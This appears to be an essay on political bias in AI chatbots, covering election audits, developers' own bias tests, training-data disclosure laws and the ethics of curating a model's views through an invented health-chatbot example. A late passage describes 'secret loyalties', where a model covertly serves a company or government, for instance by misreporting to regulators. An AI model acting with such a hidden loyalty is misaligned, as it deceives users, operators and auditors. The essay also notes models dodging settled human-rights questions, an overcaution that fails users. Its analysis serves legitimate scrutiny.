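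In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) worries that Ezrick's time at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right, could bias the site. The *Post* documented factual error rather than bias. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. The newspaper's companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), found that errors in the guides often came from the websites the chatbots cited.

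About a week after the *Post* showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's citation rate for the Ballot Brief had fallen to 4%. OpenAI says it acts when people bring problems to its attention, but the drop may have another cause. Ballotpedia, a long-established election site with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings, and it lifted the block at around the same time. The omission was accidental, but an outsider who noticed that ChatGPT never cited Ballotpedia might have suspected OpenAI of excluding it.

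If a chatbot's answers change within a week, that is evidence that pretraining didn't cause the change, since a developer can't repeat pretraining that fast. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a Missouri candidate who published questions and answers about himself on his campaign site, and chatbots' answers about him changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Texas candidate. The video appeared less than two weeks before the article, so training is a very unlikely source of the claims.

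Audits of this kind can also combine different faults in one alarming figure. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports an audit of four chatbots in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure doesn't show how many answers were biased. The same audit found that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy. For comparison, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots mostly cited such media at about the same rate as search engines did, and misled users less often.

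### Slants that depend on the user

A chatbot may also adjust its answers to the person asking. Princeton researchers tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states during the last four days before the election (Center for Information Technology Policy, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

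ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, so the researchers used the difference between two unpersonalised answers as a baseline. A personalised and an unpersonalised answer differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for advice. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

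These results are preliminary and the effect is very small, but it matters to anyone trying to trace a slant, because the same parameters produced slightly different political answers for Democrats and Republicans. In an audit that averaged over equal numbers of both, the two shifts would largely cancel out. A journalist who tested ChatGPT only from a personal account might mistake the influence of their own politics for that of the training data.

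An auditor can rule out these causes by turning off search and memory and reaching the model through its programming interface, without the developer's system prompt. A slant that remains is probably in the parameters. To tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training, the auditor also needs the base model, which companies with closed models seldom release. The Princeton researchers object that earlier audits tested models in this stripped-down form, which few members of the public use. One test therefore can't both isolate the effect of training and measure what voters see.

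### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers can test more cheaply and thoroughly than outsiders, and two of them have published their methods. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

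- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing without good reason.

On a political bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias.

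The last figure, 0.01% of all answers, is less impressive than it looks, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 2% are political, that figure equals 0.5% of the political answers. That rate would still be low, but it depends on OpenAI's definition of bias and on a grader from the same family as the models it grades. The Decoder points out that OpenAI developed its framework mainly for American English.

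The test also leaves out web search, which OpenAI treats as a separate system and which led ChatGPT to the Ballot Brief. That is a large gap for elections. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that questions about the midterms triggered a web search 92% to 95% of the time in Anthropic's tests. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, OpenAI's test omits a step that ChatGPT uses for most questions about the midterms.

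Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend the Democrats' health policy in an essay and one to defend the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic published the requests and the grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. The result is also easier to trust because Anthropic's own models didn't come first.

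But Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to behave in ways that score well on the test, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be weak evidence of how it was trained.

Anthropic also had other models grade the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time. But two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, so the agreement is good but not near perfect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 passed and Claude failed. In some, one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. In others, one side got a clearly more persuasive case. The disagreement affected Llama 4 most, so its 66% score partly reflects Claude's stricter standard of fairness.

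In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its test of whether a model will argue either side equally well on request. Scores this high leave the test little room to show improvement. Two months later, the *Post* checked which arguments models offer when nobody has named a side, and found that 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to its political questions contained only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be right, because a model could get a perfect score on Anthropic's test and still lean heavily on the *Post*'s.

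People may also notice a slant that an AI grader misses. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Anthropic says it is working with three outside organisations on a broader review that includes political conversations. An outside check would also be valuable because once a developer trains a model against its own test, a better score is no longer evidence that the model is fairer elsewhere. OpenAI says it built its test partly to train its models.

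### What forced-choice questionnaires miss

OpenAI designed its test partly in response to the Political Compass and similar questionnaires, which make a model choose between fixed options. OpenAI objects that these questionnaires cover a small part of how people use chatbots. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* similarly criticizes researchers for measuring bias with "abstract instruments designed for human test-takers" instead of realistic tasks.

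The results can also be unstable. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 52% and "disagree" 48%, a test that records only the more likely option counts this as agreement, just as it would at 99%. A slight rewording that shifts four percentage points from "agree" to "disagree" makes the test record disagreement instead. Ceron's team dealt with this by averaging thousands of answers per statement, but many studies ask each question only a few times. Averaging can't help when a model has learned to decline such questions, because forcing it to choose produces an opinion it would never have given a user.

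*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models on real social media posts from politicians in government and in opposition, which is meant to be closer to ordinary use. It combines five structured questions with open-ended replies to the posts.

The criticism applies more to the size of a model's lean than to its direction. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a study of 43 models in which 76% preferred the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race, and a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 statements on which all the leading models tested came out left of centre. Both results agree with Rozado's questionnaires and with the human raters in the Stanford study. A single model's score on one questionnaire, such as −3.2, deserves much less confidence.

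### What the law makes developers disclose

Many of these difficulties would shrink if developers said what they had done. The EU and California now require them to publish some information about their training data.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe their own crawling, and list the websites that supplied the most text, up to the top 10% of domains. They must also say whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic text. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries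 for models released before the duty began.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

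In its lawsuit, xAI argues that the California law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument has some force, since a good recipe for mixing data is worth a lot to a competitor. But as the table shows, a summary can satisfy both laws without revealing the recipe.

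| Developer's choice | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of text | Main datasets and largest websites | Sources or owners, in outline |
| What the filters removed | Only measures on copyright and illegal content | That cleaning took place, and its purpose |
| Weight given to each source | No | No |
| Synthetic text | Yes, in outline | Whether the developer used it |
| Example answers and preference data | Kinds of data, not the answers | Kinds of data, not the answers |
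| Instructions to raters | No | No |
| System prompt | No | No |
| Sources for retrieval | No | No |

The EU's list of websites is the most useful item for detecting omissions. If a major newspaper is missing from it, outsiders at least know what to ask about, although the newspaper itself may have blocked the crawler. The list omits smaller sites, which may supply most of what a model learns about a local dispute. It also doesn't show whether a developer kept a newspaper's sports pages but dropped its political reporting.

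California's question about data cleaning comes closest to covering filters, but a developer could probably satisfy it by answering "removing low-quality text." That answer would accurately describe the GPT-3 filter, but no reader could infer from it that a filter of this kind discards a third of home inspectors' pages. Readers also couldn't tell how heavily the developer weighted each source. A developer could repeat one encyclopedia seven times and use another once, and both would be listed the same way.

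Neither law would have covered most of the known cases of political steering. They cover neither xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt nor its reported instructions to tutors about "woke ideology". If xAI replaced its training corpus with text rewritten by Grok, it would have to report using synthetic text, but not which claims Grok had changed. The disclosures that the American purchasing order encourages would cover some of what the laws miss.

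To check a developer's curation properly, an auditor would need the training data before and after filtering, the model's weights, and the guidelines for raters. Neither law requires companies to give these to an independent auditor, but they could do so under a duty of confidentiality, which would largely meet xAI's objection about competitors.

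## When is it wrong for a developer to choose what a model says?

An auditor with a developer's data, weights and rater guidelines could find out how the developer had steered a model, but not whether the steering was wrong. Almost everybody accepts some selection, such as removing spam, and would object to a developer who secretly trained a model to praise its owner, but explaining what separates the two cases is harder.

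The arguments are easier to test on an invented example of two health chatbots, both copies of one base model. People ask both about a herbal sleep remedy that has no effect. The first copy learned about health only from peer-reviewed trials. Researchers have tested the remedy in twelve trials, but journals published only eight. Three of these, all small and badly run, found that the remedy helped. The other five found it no better than a placebo, and the four unpublished trials also found no benefit.

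The second copy learned only from 400 articles by a company that sells the remedy, 380 of which say it works. If each model reproduces the proportions in its texts, the trials model will say 38% of the time that the remedy works, and the seller's model will say so 95% of the time. But the seller's articles also warn people on blood thinners to avoid the remedy, because some customers complained of heavy bruising. The trials excluded such people, so the trials model's training texts don't contain this warning.

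### Does the impossibility of neutrality excuse the developer?

A developer accused of bias could argue as follows:

1. Anyone who trains a model has to select its texts and decide which answers to reward.
2. Every such selection favours some points of view over others.
3. Therefore no model can be neutral.
4. Nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame for a model's slant.

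In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues defend the third step. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that a moderate view is itself a political position, so the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, and that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality, they say, rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. This last point shows only that neutrality would be hard to recognise, not that it is impossible.

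A developer can't avoid political bias by leaving the data alone, since the open corpora already lean left. There is also no clear class of harmless texts to use instead. Ceron and colleagues observe that even experts struggle to tell apolitical documents from political but neutral ones. For example, a slight change can turn a description of a country's tax system into a text about the system's inefficiencies.

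Even if no model can be completely neutral, a developer can still be wrong to slant one. No map can show everything, but a mapmaker who moves a border to please a government is still at fault. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a question, answer with a related fact, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased. Across many conversations, it can treat all users alike or mirror each user's views. Its developer can publish a description of its leanings, and a market can offer many models with different slants.

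Fisher and colleagues rate these methods on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and each fails on at least one. Treating all users alike does best, failing only on user control. A developer who promises to be as neutral as possible has promised very little, because both this method and its opposite, mirroring each user, count as approximations to neutrality.

A more useful question is why the developer left a text out. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of neutrality may be achievable, in which the reasons for a rule don't assume that one idea of the good life is better than another. A similar test for training data is whether the selection of texts depends on their conclusions. Both corpora are narrow, but the developer of the trials model would have kept a published trial whatever its result, whereas the seller publishes articles that help to sell the remedy.

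This test has limits. A developer can choose an impartial-sounding rule because of its known effects. For example, if a drug's makers pay for most of the trials and its critics mostly write in newspapers, a rule of "peer-reviewed trials only" will favour the makers. Selecting by conclusion is also sometimes harmless. A developer who drops pages because they say the earth is flat hardly wrongs anyone.

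### Is a slanted model manipulative?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They argue that it violates autonomy, because its victims act for reasons, or towards ends, that aren't their own. Applied to language models, the argument would be:

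1. Covertly exploiting weaknesses in people's decision-making is manipulation, and manipulation violates their autonomy.
2. A developer who slants a model influences users covertly, because they can't see what the developer selected.
3. Therefore slanting a model violates users' autonomy.

The second premise covers only part of the definition, and even that part needs care. Nobody knows everything that influences them, so an influence isn't covert merely because users don't know the details of training. It matters more whether they can guess roughly how they are being influenced. Users can guess this when a seller's chatbot appears on the seller's own website, but not when the company calls the same chatbot "Independent Sleep Advice".

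A developer can also hide how it selected training data without targeting anyone's weaknesses. If the seller's staff sincerely believe in the remedy and train a chatbot on everything they have written about it, the chatbot may mislead users, but nobody has looked for their weak points. If the company instead rewards whichever answers lead to the most sales, the model may learn to frighten sleepless people at three in the morning with facts about insomnia and heart disease. That would fit the whole definition of manipulation, even if every fact were true. What a developer rewards a model for is therefore often better evidence of manipulation than a one-sided corpus.

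In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) dispute the first premise. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people question their habits and choose their own goals. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about the change and endorses it, so two leading philosophical accounts would count her as autonomous. Yet the app seems to have manipulated her. Klenk and Hancock conclude that manipulation need not reduce autonomy, and that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy must provide evidence.

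The example isn't decisive. Cordula chose the app and knows what it is for, so Susser and colleagues could deny that it influences her covertly. But the demand for evidence is fair. The experiments on users of slanted models mainly measured how much opinions or choices changed, and people may change them for reasons they would still accept if they knew how the developer had trained the model.

### May a developer withhold evidence for people's own good?

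The developer of the trials model also hides something when it leaves out the seller's articles to protect users from misleading claims. In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this kind of protection epistemic paternalism, where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge. His example was the American courtroom, where judges keep some evidence from jurors because it is likely to mislead them. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. Goldman thought such control could be justified, and that it should be judged by whether it leads people to true beliefs.

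Leaving out the seller's articles passes that test on the question of whether the remedy works. But this kind of control suits a courtroom unusually well. Jurors have a few set questions to answer, the judge knows what evidence they have heard, and lawyers for both sides can object. A developer doesn't know what users will ask or what they already believe, so an omission that prevents one error can cause another. Someone on blood thinners may ask the trials model whether the remedy is safe and be told that the trials found no serious side effects, even though the seller's articles included a warning for people on blood thinners.

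Pritchard argues that true belief may not be the only thing worth promoting, because knowledge can have practical value that merely true belief lacks. A user who has never seen the seller's claims may be right about the remedy but unable to answer a friend who repeats them. A model trained on both the articles and the trials could explain what is wrong with the claims.

A defender of epistemic paternalism also has to explain why it is good to improve people's beliefs without their consent. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock sees a dilemma: better beliefs are valuable either because they make a person's life go better or because they are valuable in themselves. The first answer fits the case of a health chatbot but raises the old question of when anyone may override people's choices for the sake of their health. The second leaves it unclear why people should accept interference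 for the sake of true beliefs they never asked for.

Another question is who may interfere. Goldman describes the protector as more reliable than the people it protects. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, rejects the idea that only experts may interfere. This may help AI companies, since their main expertise is rarely in medicine. But a company would still need reason to think it judges health articles better than its users do.

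The objection is weaker when people can easily find the withheld text elsewhere. A juror can't lawfully look up excluded evidence, but anyone can visit the seller's website, so the trials model is more like a medical encyclopedia than a judge. The objection would be stronger if people stopped looking anywhere else. The charge of paternalism also applies only to developers who mean well, so it doesn't apply to the seller, who does something worse by withholding the trials for profit.

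### Should so few companies have this power?

A developer who chooses well may still have too much power. The argument doesn't depend on any answer being false:

1. Only a few companies can train and adjust the leading models.
2. Each company's choices affect what millions of people read.
3. Nobody should have so much influence over public opinion without having to answer for it.
4. Users can seldom see these companies' choices and have no say in them.
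5. Therefore the arrangement is wrong even if the answers are good.

Serrano and colleagues support the first premise and add that nobody has settled which values a model should reflect. They therefore prefer to call the final adjustments "customization" rather than the encoding of human values. The term makes it clearer that somebody with particular tastes made them.

Companies can reply that they have a right to speak. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals, and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as protected speech. A legal right to release a slanted model doesn't make it right to do so, particularly if the owner passes off personal opinions as a machine's findings. But the right to speak is a reason against letting a government dictate the correct answers. That would also concentrate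 power further, whereas open models and competition spread it out.

People are hardest to hold to account for power that nobody knows they have. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The actor could be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in what activates them and in what the model then does. Activation can range from a fixed trigger to the model's own reading of the situation, and the resulting behavior from one planned action to anything the model judges useful.

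A narrowly loyal health chatbot might recommend the seller's remedy only when a user types a certain phrase. A broadly loyal one would look for chances to help the seller, for instance by talking a customer out of a refund or playing down a rival's good results in a report for a regulator.

Journalists and customers can object to a loyalty that a company writes into its published rules for a model, but not to a secret one. Kwon and colleagues report that it is already possible to train secret loyalties into open-weight models without detection by auditors who can only question the model. They also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This sounds like Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's opinions. But in Forethought's summary, a secret loyalty has to be intentional, and xAI says nobody intended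 Grok to do this. If so, Grok had no secret loyalty in this sense, although the effect on users was the same as if it had.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They regard secret loyalties as more sophisticated. This ranking seems right for bias that shows in most answers, but it is less convincing for bias that works by omission, which outsiders can hardly detect.

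### Who is responsible for an answer?

When a newspaper prints a falsehood, readers know whom to blame, but a chatbot's answer appears under the chatbot's name, in an impersonal tone that suggests nobody in particular chose it. Critics object that developers can benefit from this, both because their choices reach the public as a machine's findings and because they can blame the machine if those findings are false.

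Tracing an answer to its training data would help settle who is at fault. In 2023, Serrano and colleagues wrote that there was no simple and affordable way to link a generated sentence to particular training documents. OLMoTrace now helps with open corpora, but the seller in the example doesn't publish its corpus. A customer misled by its chatbot can't tell whether the cause was an article, a rater's choice or chance.

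Developers can fairly say that they don't write a model's answers and can't foresee them all. xAI, for example, presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler. These limits reduce a developer's responsibility but don't remove it. A developer is clearly responsible for an answer it trained a model to give, and for one that ordinary testing would have revealed. It is less to blame for a bizarre reply to a question nobody could have expected, provided it corrects the fault once it knows.

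Users bear some responsibility too. Serrano and colleagues recall an older debate about software that compared tools, which people control directly and remain fully responsible for, with agents, to which people delegate tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot about a remedy has delegated the choice of evidence. That person is still responsible for deciding whether to take the remedy, but the developer is responsible for the evidence it left out.

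### What developers can say in their defence

Newspapers, encyclopedias and libraries also choose what to include, and few people think that an editor wrongs readers by having a point of view. If developers are like editors, they may have one too. But editors also have duties. They put their names to what they publish, print corrections and label advertisements. Without a label, the seller's chatbot resembles an advertisement disguised as a news article. Newspaper readers can also discuss the same page with each other, whereas each chatbot user gets a separate answer in private.

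Developers can also defend their choices on the grounds that users can switch models, but only if the alternatives differ and users can tell how. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues judged that the market was not yet politically varied, because most models leaned left. Employers and schools also choose models for other people. The defence fails completely if the slant is secret, because users who don't know about it have no reason to switch.

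Accuracy sometimes requires taking a side. Fisher and colleagues accept that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a model that tries to be neutral may have to include misinformation. They also found a case of excessive balance. They asked several models for their opinions on 48 statements based on the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and considered a direct answer appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. The Declaration forbids slavery and torture, and treating those as open questions does not make a model fairer.

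Anyone who slants a model can claim to be promoting the truth, as Musk does, so this defence should count only when outsiders can check the claim. For the sleep remedy, they can do so by reading the trials.

Finally, a developer who does not select lets harmful text through. In the same study, GPT-4o refused all 30 highly harmful political questions, whereas Llama 3.3 failed to refuse 30% and DeepSeek-R1 83%. This is a good reason to train a model to refuse such requests, and to remove threats and instructions for violence from a corpus. It does not justify other kinds of selection, such as dropping a competitor's articles.

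### Five standards and two chatbots

If neutrality can't be the standard, a developer needs another. The usual candidates are balance, accuracy, disclosure, user choice and pluralism, and they lead to different judgments of the two health chatbots.

| Standard | Trials model | Seller's model |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Reports favourable and unfavourable trials | Fails, with 95% of its articles on one side |
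| Accuracy | Better on whether the remedy works, but misses the warning | Wrong on whether the remedy works, but gives the warning |
| Disclosure | Fails if the developer doesn't describe its sources | Passes if the seller describes its sources |
| User choice | Passes if people can easily use another model | Passes on the same condition |
| Pluralism among models | Adds little if similar models exist | Adds a different point of view |

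Before a developer can balance the training data, someone has to decide what counts as each side. If a model were trained with equal weight on the two corpora, 66% of its statements about the remedy would be that it works, a much higher share than for the trials model, although the remedy does nothing. Counting each published trial once would lower this to 38%. Even that is too favourable, because counting all twelve trials, not only the published ones, would give 25%.

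Accuracy is the obvious standard for whether a pill works, and a developer who cared only about accuracy would base the model's answer on the trials and add the seller's warning about blood thinners. But accuracy can't settle whether a slight chance of better sleep is worth $30 a month. Accurate answers can also conceal the values behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models on decisions that organisations make. In one field, the models' outputs were about equally accurate, but their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the intended one. Two health models could likewise pass the same test while one prioritised patients' safety and the other a company's sales.

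If disclosure is the standard, a less reliable model can be judged more acceptable than a more reliable one. The seller's chatbot meets the standard if it carries the notice "Trained only on articles by a company that sells this remedy", even though it still recommends the remedy. The trials model fails if its developer discloses nothing. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and name possible sources of bias. They warn that users who know about a bias may still be influenced by it, as happened in the experiment with partisan chatbots. Disclosure therefore makes influence less hidden but does little to keep a model from misleading people.

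Letting people choose a chatbot respects those who know the facts and still prefer the seller's. But people who already believe in the remedy will probably pick the model that agrees with them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation as steering a model to a particular user's values. This is reasonable when a user values herbal medicine for cultural reasons and wants advice that takes this into account, but dangerous if the model also changes what it says the remedy does to people on blood thinners.

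Pluralism can mean variety among models or within one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds within a single model:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective on request.
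- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Overton pluralism depends on what counts as a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. "The remedy works" could qualify on both grounds, since three trials support it and successful advertising could persuade plenty of people. The seller could in effect pay to have the claim included among the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Under this advice, the model's answer would be that three small trials found a benefit and five better ones didn't, which is more useful than a bare yes or no.

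Developers can increasingly train this behaviour directly, although someone still has to decide which views the model should include. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single small model can learn the behaviour, whereas a closely related earlier method combined several models and needed another to summarise their answers.

Under the distributional standard, if 80% of a country's adults believe the remedy works, the model should say in 80% of its answers that it works. The seller's model, at 95%, is then much closer to the target than the trials model, at 38%. This is a sensible target for a model that simulates a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but a terrible one for a model that gives medical advice.

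Variety among models has a similar weakness, because it can correct errors only if people compare the models. Somebody who can't sleep will probably ask one chatbot and take its advice. Fisher and colleagues base their case for variety on the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that the best ideas win through open competition. By that standard, the seller's chatbot adds more to the market than a second trials model would.

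No single standard works for every question, so which one comes first should depend on the kind of question. Accuracy should come first when the question is whether the remedy works, and balance should then mean weighing the evidence instead of counting sources. Whether the remedy is worth the money has no correct answer to train towards, so a range of views or the user's own values would be a better guide. Disclosure matters in both cases, because without it users can't choose well and outsiders can't object. Deciding which questions are factual is also a use of power, so developers should publish those decisions too.

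Judged this way, the seller does wrong by withholding trials because of their results, and by hiding the source of the advice if it leaves off the label. With the label, the source would no longer be hidden, but the chatbot would still tell people that a useless pill works. The developer of the trials model is less at fault, but it should tell users that unpublished trials are missing from the model's training data, so that someone on blood thinners has a reason to ask a pharmacist.
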